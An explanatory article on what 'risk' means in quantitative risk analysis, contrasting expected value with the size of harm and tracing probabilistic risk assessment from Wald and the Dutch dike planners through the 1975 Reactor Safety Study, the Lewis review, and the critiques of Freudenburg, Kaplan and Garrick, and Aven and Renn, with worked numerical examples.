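# Risk as Expected Value or as Size of Harm, and the Social-Science Critique of Quantitative Risk Analysis

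## What risk analysts mean by risk

Risk analysis is the systematic study of what could go wrong with an activity, how likely each mishap is, and how much harm it would do. Engineers, regulators, insurers and health agencies use it to set safety standards or decide which dangers to spend money on first. Many of them define "the risk" as a single number, the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the size of the harm. Outside the profession, people often use the word to mean how bad things could get. Sociologists, psychologists and philosophers have argued for about half a century over how much the analysts' number leaves out, and much of that argument stems from the definition.

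Suppose a dam above a town of 5,000 people has a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapsing in any one year, and a collapse would kill everyone in the town. An engineer who multiplies the chance of collapse by the number of deaths gets an average of 0.05 deaths a year. A road junction outside the town, where one driver dies every four years, averages 0.25 deaths a year, five times as many. If "risk" means this product, the junction is the greater risk. A resident who insists that the dam is the greater risk may accept every figure but use "a great risk" to mean one that could wipe out the town.

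The engineer's figure is an *expected value*. The resident means the *magnitude* of the hazard, which is how large the harm would be if the event happened, whatever its probability. No authority has settled which of these "risk" should mean. Fischhoff, Hope and Watson write in *Defining Risk* that the word's meaning has caused confusion and controversy from the beginning. According to *On how to conceptualise and describe risk*, none of the many attempts at a unified definition has been broadly accepted in practice, perhaps because the research is too young, and perhaps because academics tend to make new proposals and criticize other people's.

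### Five senses of the word

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes five common technical uses of "risk" in his *Risk* entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The smoking examples here are his.

1. An unwanted event that may or may not occur. Lung cancer is a risk that smokers face.
2. The cause of such an event. Smoking is a major health risk.
3. The probability of such an event. The risk that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%.
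4. The expected value of such an event. The risk from the dam is 0.05 deaths a year.
5. The fact that someone decides with known probabilities. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel makes a "decision under risk".

Quantitative risk analysis means any method that states risk in numbers for probability and harm. The dispute over it is mostly about expected value, which Hansson calls the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines. Hansson also notes that some risk analysts accept no other meaning.

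The list does not include magnitude as a separate meaning of "risk". The plain use of the word for an unwanted event comes closest, since people who rank unwanted events without attaching probabilities to them have little to go by except how bad each one would be. TU Delft's engineering text *Definition of Risk* takes two meanings from the Oxford dictionary: a situation involving exposure to danger, which emphasizes consequences, and the possibility that something unpleasant will happen, which emphasizes probability. The text describes either meaning on its own as less realistic. A 50% chance of losing €1,000 differs from a 50% chance of losing €100, and the risk of losing a fixed sum depends on how likely the loss is, so neither the probability nor the sum is enough to describe the risk.

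This argument seems to show that anyone comparing risks needs to know both the probability and the size of the harm, but it does not show that she has to multiply them. The resident below the dam could know both figures and still give the size of the disaster more weight than multiplication would.

People outside the profession do not always judge risk by magnitude either. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, Sandman (2016) discussed a comparison between the risk of a car crash and that of a mass extinction, and observed that people may dismiss a danger like mass extinction if it arouses little outrage and they focus on its low probability. So it is only roughly true that experts mean expected value by "risk" and everyone else means magnitude.

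Decision theorists speak of "risk" when the person choosing knows the relevant probabilities, and of "uncertainty" when she knows only some of them or none. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight similarly distinguished measurable risks from unmeasurable uncertainties. People use the words differently in everyday speech. In Hansson's example, a walker who does not know whether a grass snake is poisonous is uncertain, but she runs no risk of poisoning because the species has no poison.

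Under decision theorists' strict definition, hardly anything outside a casino counts as risk. Engineers who have watched a component for decades know its failure rate well enough to treat the figure as given, but for a new type of component they may have only experts' estimates. An expected value looks the same in both cases. According to a speaker on a University of Stavanger (2025) podcast, experts and the public differ partly because experts often restrict themselves to probabilities, expected values and historical data, while lay people may be taking account of uncertainty that those leave out.

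### The formula

An expected value, or statistical expectation, is the sum over all possible outcomes of each outcome's probability times its size:

$$E = \sum_i p_i c_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $c_i$ is the size of its consequences. The dam had only two outcomes, collapse and no collapse, and the second does no harm, so the sum reduces to a single product. Most hazards have more than two outcomes. Suppose a chemical warehouse can have at most one accident a year, which may be a small leak, a fire or an explosion.

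| Outcome in one year | Probability | People injured | Probability × injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Fire | 0.01 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Explosion | 0.0001 | 4,000 | 0.4 |
| Nothing | 0.8899 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.9 |

The expected harm is 0.9 injuries a year, averaged over a very long run of years. In almost nine years out of ten, nobody gets hurt. The magnitude of the worst case is 4,000 injuries, however small the probability of an explosion becomes.

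The explosion contributes more to the total than the leak or the fire, although the people who work there will very probably never see one. The total is therefore sensitive to the estimate that experience does least to check. If the true probability of an explosion were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would rise from 0.9 to 4.5 injuries a year, and decades without an explosion would be compatible with either value. The probability of a leak is much easier to correct, because leaks happen about once every ten years and analysts can soon check the estimate against the records.

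All the consequences in the formula need a common unit, or they can't be added together. Analysts often count deaths, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a different measure of severity gives a different "risk". If nobody dies of the injuries in the table, an analyst who counts only deaths will put the warehouse's expected harm at zero. Some events can happen several times in a year, and analysts then use a frequency instead of a probability. A junction with three crashes a year has a frequency of 3, while a probability can't be higher than 1. For rare events the two figures are almost equal.

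### From statistics to reactor safety

Mathematicians have calculated expected values since the seventeenth century, but calling them "risk" is much more recent. The statistician Abraham Wald used the word this way in 1939. He wanted to compare rules for drawing conclusions from data, such as a rule for rejecting a batch of lamps when a sample contains too many duds. Any such rule will sometimes lead to a wrong conclusion. Wald assigned a loss to each possible error and called a rule's average loss, given the true state of affairs, its risk.

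Dutch flood planners put expected loss to practical use in the 1950s. In February 1953 a North Sea storm surge broke the dikes in the south-west of the Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. The government appointed a committee to plan what became the Delta Works, a system of dams, storm barriers and stronger dikes. The mathematician David van Dantzig, who worked on the problem for the committee, treated the height of a dike as an economic question. Every extra metre costs money and makes a flood less likely. In its simplest form, the planner looks for the height $h$ that makes

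$$I(h) + p(h)\,V$$

as small as possible, where $I(h)$ is the cost of building to that height, $p(h)$ the probability of a flood and $V$ the damage that a flood would do. The second term is an expected loss. Van Dantzig published his analysis in 1956, so the date of 1953 that some histories give for the Dutch use of the definition marks the start of the planning and not the finished calculation.

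In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which estimated the danger from accidents at nuclear power plants. Hansson credits this study with introducing the expected-value sense of "risk" into risk analysis. The earlier dates are compatible with this, because Wald was writing about statistical procedures and the Dutch planners about the economics of dikes.

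According to the National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, the question was once simply whether a danger was present, as when an inspector asked whether a food was adulterated. The sociologists William Freudenburg and Susan Pastor describe a similar shift in *Public Responses to Technological Risks* (1992). On the older view, a facility is either safe or dangerous, and the regulator must find the dividing line and perhaps add a small margin. On the probabilistic view, a broad grey area separates the clearly safe from the clearly dangerous, and no single limit within it satisfies every aim a regulator is supposed to meet. People who live next to a plant want the limit close to the safe end, while the industry that pays for compliance wants it nearer the dangerous end. Freudenburg and Pastor call the move to probabilistic assessment in the early 1970s "a choice of how to interpret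 risk" and deny that it was inevitable.

Some fields and analysts define risk differently. In finance, since Harry Markowitz's work of 1952, risk has usually meant how much a return varies, so a loss known to be certain carries no risk, however large it is. In the early 1980s some analysts, including a study group of the Royal Society in Britain, tried to define risk as probability alone. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed in 1981 that risk is a list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequences, now known as the risk triplet. The International Organization for Standardization now defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. Expected value has nevertheless remained the most common technical sense, probably in part because a single number is convenient for comparing hazards and setting limits.

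### William Freudenburg

Freudenburg (1951–2010) came from Nebraska, earned a doctorate in sociology at Yale, and taught at Washington State University, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of California, Santa Barbara. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2010) lists early studies of towns that grew suddenly around energy projects, then work on public attitudes to nuclear power and offshore oil, and late books on Hurricane Katrina and the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. He also gained some direct experience of official risk decisions as a fellow for a year with the House of Representatives committee responsible for energy, an adviser to the Department of the Interior on offshore drilling, and a member of National Research Council committees on radioactive waste.

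Freudenburg argued in *Perceived risk, real risk* (1988), published in *Science*, that assessors need social science to get their probabilities and consequences right, and not only to explain the results to the public. In *Nothing Recedes Like Success* (1992), he describes the work of risk assessment as including "the estimation of probabilities and consequences of hazard events". This is the closest his account comes to a definition of risk. It describes what an assessor has to estimate but leaves open how to combine the two estimates. Here he accepts that both probability and harm belong in the assessment, but questions how well analysts measure them.

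Freudenburg also distinguishes a technology's real risk, meaning the danger it actually poses, from the risk that analysts calculate. The federal government had picked Nevada as the place to study for a national store of high-level nuclear waste. In *Organizational Management of Long-Term Risks* (1991), a report for the state, he asked whether Nevada could plan on the official risk estimates for transporting the waste, or whether it would be more prudent to expect the real risks to differ substantially from them. A third quantity is perceived risk, which is how large people judge a risk to be. Defenders of nuclear power tended to compare the public's perceptions with the analysts' calculations and to treat the calculations as the reality. But because calculated risk can differ from real risk, a disagreement between experts and the public does not show which side is wrong.

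Freudenburg limits his claims to technologies that institutions have to manage for years, decades or even centuries. He says the claims may not apply to other kinds of assessment, such as estimating the effect of one dose of a poison from data on another. He is most concerned with technologies whose accidents could have massive consequences but are, in the analysts' judgement, extremely unlikely. For these hazards, as with the dam, expected value differs most from the size of the harm, and it depends most on a probability that nobody can easily check.

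Freudenburg counted himself among risk assessors and attributed the field's problems to unintentional omissions, not dishonesty. He wanted his colleagues to be more careful about "our readiness to believe the numbers we produce". In *Risk, responsibility and recreancy* (2001), he accepts that statistical risks of death fell significantly over the previous century while public concern grew, and suggests that increasing specialisation may explain both. Specialists have made people safer but also more dependent on strangers who may not do their jobs.

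Freudenburg and other critics say that the number leaves out the limits of what analysts know, because nobody can list every way a complicated system might fail, and a failure nobody has thought of adds nothing to the calculated probability. They also say it reflects too little of how organisations behave, including what Freudenburg calls recreancy, the failure of institutions to do the duty society has entrusted to them. Finally, they say it leaves out people's judgements and values about which losses count as harm, who should bear them and whether those people agreed to bear them.

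## How a probabilistic risk assessment reaches its number

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is an engineering method for estimating the probability of an accident when there are too few past cases to count, such as the collapse of one particular dam or a kind of reactor accident that has never happened. The analyst breaks the accident down into smaller failures that have happened often enough to count, such as a pump that won't start or a valve that sticks, and combines their probabilities into one for the whole accident.

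### From a fault to an expected harm

In an invented reactor, the fuel melts if the cooling stops. The analyst first lists the *initiating events*, the faults that could set off an accident. At a real plant these include broken pipes, power cuts and earthquakes, each with many variants. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, recommends working with classes of scenarios, because extra detail would make the number of scenarios unmanageable and might add nothing useful. In the invented plant, only one fault matters, and it stops the normal cooling about once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 a year.

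The analyst then draws an *event tree*, which starts at the fault and runs forward in time. The tree splits wherever a safety system may work or fail, or chance affects how bad the accident gets. After the fault, the backup cooling either works or doesn't. If it doesn't, the fuel melts, and the containment building (a sealed shell around the reactor) either holds or leaks. If it leaks, the wind blows the radioactive material either towards the nearest town or away from it.

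Each split needs a probability. Some come straight from records, such as how often the wind blows towards the town. For the failure of a safety system the analyst usually draws a *fault tree*, which runs backward from the failure to its possible causes and joins them with "or" and "and" gates. The backup cooling has two pumps, and either is enough. A pump fails if its motor won't start (4 times in 1,000), or its valve sticks (3 in 1,000), or a technician has left it switched off (3 in 1,000). At an "or" gate the analyst adds small probabilities like these, so each pump fails about once in 100 demands. The cooling as a whole fails only if pump A *and* pump B fail. If the two failures have nothing to do with each other, the analyst can multiply:

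$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$$

The plant loses its cooling about once in 100,000 years.

The last steps are to estimate the harm at the end of each branch and calculate the expected value, as with the chemical warehouse. Suppose the containment leaks in 1 of every 10 meltdowns, the wind blows towards the town a fifth of the time, and a leak kills 1,000 people when the wind blows towards the town and 10 when it doesn't.

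| End of the branch | Frequency per year | Deaths | Frequency × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup cooling works | 0.09999 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel melts, containment holds | 0.000009 | 0 | 0 |
| Containment leaks, wind away from town | 0.0000008 | 10 | 0.000008 |
| Containment leaks, wind towards town | 0.0000002 | 1,000 | 0.0002 |
| Total | 0.1 | | 0.000208 |

The expected harm is about 0.0002 deaths a year, and nearly all of it comes from an accident that is expected to happen once in five million years. The rows, before they are added up, are a small risk triplet.

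According to Paté-Cornell, the component figures can come from the plant's own records, records of similar equipment elsewhere, tests, engineering models and expert opinion. The first analysts of nuclear power plants, for instance, learned a good deal from the reactors in US Navy submarines. Where there are no useful statistics, analysts use Bayesian probabilities, which express how strongly the available evidence, including experts' judgement, supports a claim. Paté-Cornell warns that some experts "may not even know what they do not know", and thinks experts are most useful on the parts of a problem they have experience of.

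Real trees are much larger than this one. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, estimated that a real system may have billions of possible paths, so analysts have to choose a manageable set that they hope contains the important ones. Each branch also allows only two outcomes, even for things that come in degrees. A valve can be partly open and leak, and some fires go out early while others spread. But Lewis and colleagues rejected the charge that the method is fundamentally flawed, since the trees are only a way of applying logic. They thought the difficulties lay in the data and in how well the trees match the plant.

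### When one error disables both pumps

The multiplication at the "and" gate assumed that the pumps fail independently. Suppose that there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single maintenance error has disabled both of them, perhaps because the same technician fitted the same wrong part twice. The chance of losing both pumps when the plant needs them is now about 0.001 + 0.0001, and the plant loses its cooling

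$$0.1 \times 0.0011 = 0.00011$$

times a year, or about once in 9,000 years. One unlikely error has raised the figure elevenfold. The expected harm rises by the same factor, from about 0.0002 to 0.0023 deaths a year.

Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*: several parts fail together for the same reason. Bad maintenance is one such cause, and a flood or an earthquake that hits the whole plant is another. The rule that covers every case, as Paté-Cornell explains, is that the probability of two events together equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second *given the first*:

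$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

If the pumps are independent, pump A's failure does not change the probability that pump B fails, so the second factor stays at 1 in 100. When the analyst accounts for the maintenance error, the second factor is about 1 in 10, because pump A's failure makes it more likely that someone serviced both pumps incorrectly.

The assumption that the pumps fail independently needs particular scrutiny, partly because ordinary testing does little to check it. The maintenance error raises each pump's failure rate only from 1% to 1.1%. Operators who test the pumps one at a time would need a very large number of tests to notice the difference, and would still not learn that the extra failures come in pairs.

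The more backups a plant has, the more its calculated risk depends on the assumption that they fail independently. Suppose the owners add a third pump. If all three pumps fail independently, the plant loses its cooling once in ten million years, a hundredfold improvement. If the maintenance error can disable all three, the plant loses its cooling about once in 10,000 years, hardly better than with two pumps.

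### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, struggled for years to get believable probabilities from this kind of reasoning. *WASH-1400* (Bartel 2016), a history written for the AEC's successor as regulator, describes several failures. In one, the head of statistics at the Hanford plutonium works proposed in 1953 to calculate the probability of a disaster from the chain of small malfunctions leading to it. Within eight months his company, General Electric, found it could not get realistic figures. It had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and its statisticians and reactor engineers did not know each other's fields.

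In 1957 the AEC published a study of the worst accident it could foresee at a power reactor. The consequences were alarming, but the study could not rigorously estimate how unlikely they were, and some of the experts consulted refused to give a number. When the AEC tried to update the study in 1965, larger reactors made the consequences even worse. A contractor it hired to calculate the probability of a catastrophic accident produced figures between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 trillion a year. The lower figure would mean one accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The AEC recognised that the figures were far too low and never published the update. Bartel attributes the low figures to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel, a critic of nuclear power, asked to see the update. The AEC refused but promised a new study.

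*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that the AEC adviser Stephen Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in March 1972 to plan the study. According to Bartel, Rasmussen warned him that the data might be too thin for accurate results, and Hanauer answered that they might have to learn by trying. The AEC's written instructions that August also accepted that the results would be imprecise in some respects. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in January 1975, published the final report that October.

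The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The team used event trees to define thousands of accident paths and fault trees to estimate how often the safety systems on each path would fail. It then combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data, which gave 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population. The calculated probability of a core melt was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With the 100 reactors that the country expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance each year of a meltdown somewhere. The most likely meltdown would kill nobody, because little radioactivity would escape. The chances of something worse looked like this:

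| Deaths soon after the accident | One reactor, per year | 100 reactors, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3,000,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The study estimated that someone living near a reactor had a 1 in 5 billion chance of dying this way each year, compared with the average American's 1 in 4,000 chance of dying in a car accident. About 15 million people lived within 25 miles of a current or planned site, so the expected value is roughly 0.003 early deaths a year for the whole industry.

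The study's executive summary compared these figures with those for other dangers. It put the chance of the 100 reactors killing 1,000 or more people in a year at 1 in a million, the same as for a meteorite hitting an American population centre. This became the report's best-known claim, though it was often repeated in altered form. Freudenburg and Pastor, for example, report the conclusion as being that the average citizen is less likely to die from a nuclear plant than from a falling meteorite, but the summary compared the chances of large disasters and found them equal.

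The comparison was weaker than it sounded. Nobody had ever recorded a meteorite disaster of that size, so the study was comparing one untested calculation with another. It also counted only the deaths expected within about a year. For an accident with a 1 in a million chance per reactor per year, the study calculated about 170 additional cancer deaths a year, mostly over a few decades, which could mean several thousand in all. The summary reported these separately and explained that it had no similar figures for the other dangers. It also correctly pointed out that these deaths would be hard to detect among the 17,000 cancer deaths a year expected anyway in an exposed population of 10 million, but that does not reduce the number of people killed.

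The summary acknowledged that its probabilities might be too high or too low by a factor of five, and its estimates of deaths by a factor of four. It also conceded that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but said the team was unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

### What the Lewis review praised and faulted

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear power, told the NRC in 1977 that many people thought the report gave a misleading impression of certainty. He asked for a new summary. The NRC instead appointed seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the whole study. The group included past critics and defenders of the report and spent a year on the review.

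Lewis and colleagues called the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely. They thought the study had made the discussion of reactor safety more rational, worked out the course of many kinds of accident, and provided the most complete picture of accident probabilities then available. They also defended its use of experts' subjective probabilities, comparing them with racecourse odds, which are only opinions but match the results remarkably well over time. The comparison helps less with the rarest events, because people who set racing odds see results every day. The reviewers singled out the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel as a case where the experts had no experience to draw on.

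The reviewers criticized how the study had carried out the method. It had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others, many of which lacked an automatic pump shutdown that reduced one calculated probability tenfold. The reviewers found its reasons for treating fires and earthquakes as negligible unconvincing, and outside experts struggled to follow and check its calculations. Some errors made the risk look larger. The study gave operators little credit for improvising during an accident, and it made one arbitrary adjustment that raised the estimated risk. The reviewers remarked that this adjustment to the probabilities would have caused an outcry if it had made the risk look smaller.

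They were harshest about a common-cause calculation. Control rods stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core, and the study needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts, judging by the study's result. If rods fail independently, three fail together once in a trillion attempts. If, in 1% of the cases where one rod fails, they all do, the figure is one in a million. Unsure which to believe, the team took the square root of the product of the two:

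$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

An ordinary average of the same two figures is about 1 in 2 million, 500 times higher. Nothing about control rods favoured one kind of average over the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the "degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind". They would have preferred the team to give only upper and lower bounds. They did not claim that this calculation affected the overall result more than others did. It had attracted so much criticism because its mathematics was clear enough for critics to show exactly what was wrong.

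The reviewers could not tell whether the study's probability of a meltdown was too high or too low. They were certain that the stated range, a factor of 5 either way, was too narrow, but could not say by how much. Interviewed on the *Nuclear Reactors* episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but said nobody had a way to measure whether they were.

Too narrow a range matters even to someone who cares only about the expected value. The study reported medians, and the true figure is as likely to lie above a median as below it. An expected value needs the mean, which a small chance of a much higher figure pulls upwards. For the lognormal distribution that the study used (a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values), the relation is

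$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

where $\sigma$ measures the width of the uncertainty. If a factor of 5 either way covers 90% of the possibilities, the mean is about 1.6 times the median. If the factor should have been 25, the mean is nearly 7 times the median. An analyst who is too sure of a perfectly unbiased median will therefore still put the expected harm too low.

In its policy statement of January 1979, the NRC accepted the findings and withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary. It also said it no longer considered the study's figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident reliable. But the statement supported wider use of PRA in regulation wherever the data were good enough, so headlines reporting that the NRC had disowned the study were only partly true. When NRC staff checked where they had relied on the study, they found only three matters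 to reconsider.

EPRI, the nuclear industry's research institute, disagreed with the reviewers about the study's figures. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that they were at most about four times too low and most likely too high. Later comparisons with operating experience were less favorable to the study. The NRC's history page on the *Reactor Safety Study* now says the team presented its probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty".

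### The practitioners' case

Many engineers who use PRA would accept most of these criticisms and still defend the method, because they do not value it mainly for the final number. Their best evidence is the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Before the study, safety experts had worried most about a large pipe breaking. The study found that small leaks of cooling water, routine disturbances and human errors contributed more to the risk than people had thought, and Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and rules did not adequately reflect this. On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a relief valve at the plant stuck open. The operators' instruments wrongly indicated that it had closed, cooling water escaped, and part of the core melted. The study had not predicted that accident, but it had drawn attention to accidents of that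 kind.

The study had also pointed to the danger of a plant losing all its electric power, although the NRC did not issue a rule on that until 1988. In one of the two reactors, the largest contributor to the chance of a meltdown was a problem with a check valve, which the plants concerned had dealt with by 1978. Bartel reports that Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis panel who later ran the NRC's research office, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". Budnitz is well informed but not neutral, and his claim about the frequencies is much more open to dispute than his claim about the accident sequences.

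PRA also lets engineers rank safety measures by how much each reduces the risk for the money. Paté-Cornell argues that a verbal judgement such as "the risk is small" does not allow a rational comparison of dangers and generally ignores the dependencies between failures. In the invented plant, preventing the shared maintenance error, perhaps by having different crews service the two pumps, would cut the frequency of lost cooling by about 91%. A third pump, which many people would probably buy if they had no calculation, would cut it by about 9%.

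Some mistakes in the inputs don't change this ranking. If the original fault happens once a year instead of once in ten years, every frequency rises tenfold and the separate crews are still the better choice. But if the chance of the shared error is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the third pump cuts the frequency by about 90% and the separate crews cut it by only 9%. Practitioners are right that relative figures are often more trustworthy than absolute ones, since many errors cancel out, but an error about a common cause may not.

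The practitioners' other main argument is that a PRA opens its assumptions to criticism. In the control-rod calculation, for example, the reviewers could find the bad step, replace it and work out how much the answer changed. They could not have done that with an engineer's assurance that the rods were safe. But this only works if outsiders can follow the calculation, and for much of the Reactor Safety Study they could not.

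After the Lewis review in the 1970s, researchers worked on ways to include earthquakes, fires and human error in the method. The NRC formally endorsed PRA in 1995 and now uses it alongside engineering judgement. Paté-Cornell extends it to medicine, terrorism and cyberattacks, and traces technical failures back through operators' actions to the managers who hired the operators and set their deadlines. She wants analysts to keep preferences about risk out of their estimates and leave them for the later decision about what to do. She also wants analysts to include disasters that look very improbable, so that anyone who chooses to ignore one has to do so openly.

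According to Paté-Cornell, the result should usually be a probability distribution of losses, which shows the chance that the harm will exceed each level. She calls the expected value "simple but insufficient" as a definition of risk. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, like the resident below the dam, needs to see the distribution.

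## What multiplying probability by harm leaves out

Suppose a mountain road outside a city kills exactly 10 people every year. A tank of poisonous gas inside the city has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting each year and would kill 100,000 people if it did. The road's expected toll is 1 × 10 and the tank's is 0.0001 × 100,000, so both average 10 deaths a year. An analyst who uses "risk" to mean expected value has to call the two risks equal.

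The people of the city will experience them very differently. Over 50 years the road kills 500 people. The chance that the tank gets through the same 50 years without bursting is

$$0.9999^{50} \approx 0.995$$

so there is a 99.5% chance that it kills nobody and about a 0.5% chance that it kills 100,000. It never kills 10 people in a year. Its average lies between the only two possible outcomes and is nowhere near the worse one.

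The *standard deviation*, the usual measure of how widely outcomes spread around their average, separates the two hazards. The road's is zero, because its toll never varies. The tank's is

$$\sqrt{0.0001 \times 0.9999} \times 100{,}000 \approx 1{,}000$$

deaths a year, a hundred times its expected toll. Some social scientists build spread into the definition of risk. The TU Delft text lists 11 formal definitions from the social sciences, and one of them adds a weighted share of the variance (the standard deviation squared) to the expected value. Another is the seriousness of the worst possible consequence, which is what the resident below the dam meant by a great risk.

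*Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) points out that a single risk value does not distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones, and that the difference matters for insurance. Suppose an insurer pays $1 million for each death and charges $10 million a year to cover either hazard, which is the expected cost of the claims. The road's premiums cover its claims every year, but after 50 years of insuring the tank, the insurer has collected $500 million towards a possible claim of $100 billion.

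### Two risk curves with the same area

A *risk curve* shows the probability that the harm will reach or exceed each possible size. To draw one, an analyst ranks the outcomes by severity and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. At the chemical warehouse, the probability of at least 4,000 injuries in a year is 0.0001, the probability of at least 30 is 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101, and the probability of at least 2 is 0.1101.

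| Deaths in one year | Probability, road | Probability, tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 10 or more | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 11 or more | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 or more | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 100,001 or more | 0 | 0 |

On a graph with deaths along the bottom and probability up the side, the road's curve runs level at a height of 1 as far as 10 deaths and then drops to zero. The tank's curve lies almost flat on the bottom line, at a height of 0.0001, but stretches as far as 100,000. Each curve encloses a rectangle. The road's is 10 wide and 1 high, the tank's is 100,000 wide and 0.0001 high, and both have an area of 10. The area under a risk curve always equals the expected value:

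$$E = \int_0^\infty P(\text{harm} > x)\,dx$$

Anyone who reports only the expected value is reporting the area and discarding the shape.

If one hazard's curve lies below another's at every size of harm, almost everyone can agree that it is the smaller risk. The curves for the road and the tank cross just above 10 deaths, so the graph alone doesn't show which risk is larger. Someone has to judge how much a small chance of a huge loss matters compared with the certainty of a modest one.

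Engineers usually draw these graphs on logarithmic scales, because the harms range from one death to many thousands. When the harm is a number of deaths, they call the graph an FN curve. TU Delft traces FN curves to the nuclear industry of the 1960s and reports that many other industries now use them to set limits as well as display results. The Reactor Safety Study's chances of at least 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths are three points on such a curve. On logarithmic scales, equal areas no longer look equal, so readers can't judge the expected value by eye.

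### The risk triplet

The best-known argument against the single number came from two risk analysts who used numbers every day. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, start from three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer consists of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its consequences $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set of answers:

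$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

The tank's set has two members, (bursts, 0.0001, 100,000 deaths) and (holds, 0.9999, no deaths). The road's has one, (an ordinary year, 1, 10 deaths). The sets differ, but multiplying each probability by its number of deaths and adding the results gives 10 for both. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. They call "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates an unlikely disaster with a frequent mishap, and they write that a single number is "not a big enough concept" to communicate risk.

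Kaplan and Garrick did not think one curve was enough either, because analysts may be unsure that the tank bursts once in 10,000 years. They might be 50% confident that it bursts no more than once in 20,000 years, and 90% confident that it bursts no more than once in 2,000. Each level of confidence then has its own curve, so a full description of the risk is a family of curves. Kaplan and Garrick reserve *frequency* for how often something would happen over a very large number of trials, and *probability*, in the Bayesian sense, for confidence about that frequency. They noted that the Lewis review's main criticism of the Reactor Safety Study had concerned this uncertainty about its curves.

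A risk analysis can describe consequences with more than one number. Kaplan and Garrick's table for a 1,000-mile rail shipment of spent nuclear fuel gives the probability that at least a certain number of people receive at least a certain dose of radiation. The same analysis can include deaths and property damage without converting lives into money.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, but answered that the alternatives to building a reactor also have scenarios nobody has thought of. They also proposed a category, "other", for everything not on the list. Analysts would estimate its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet, because anything that had happened would be on the list.

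That evidence is real but weak for rare disasters. If 1,000 reactor-years have passed without an unlisted accident, a true frequency of 3 in 1,000 per reactor-year is hard to believe, because it would give only about a 5% chance of that record. But frequencies of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million both fit the record well, so choosing between them depends on what the analyst assumed at the start.

In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, a talk to the Society for Risk Analysis, Kaplan (1997) recalled that one of the society's first acts was to set up a committee to define "risk". After four years the committee gave up and recommended that each author choose a definition and explain it. Kaplan still defined risk as the complete set of triplets. Troxell and colleagues consider even the triplet too narrow, partly because it assumes that analysts can reliably list and quantify the consequences.

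### Uncertainty in place of probability

The risk scientist Terje Aven and the sociologist Ortwin Renn took probability out of the definition of risk. *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain* (Aven and Renn, 2009) defines risk as "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences" of an activity, with respect to something that people value. On this view, probability is only a tool for describing the uncertainty, and sometimes describes it poorly.

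Aven (2010) describes an analyst in the 1970s estimating the chance that a diver on offshore oil projects will develop health problems over the next 30 years. Little evidence at the time pointed to serious harm, so the analyst says 1%. Many divers later became severely ill. The analyst may have summarized the evidence fairly, but the 1% figure did not reflect how poorly people understood the long-term effects of diving. Aven therefore wants every description of a risk to include the knowledge behind the probabilities. On the University of Stavanger podcast, he suggests statements such as "less than 1%, on relatively weak evidence", followed by the assumptions that might be wrong.

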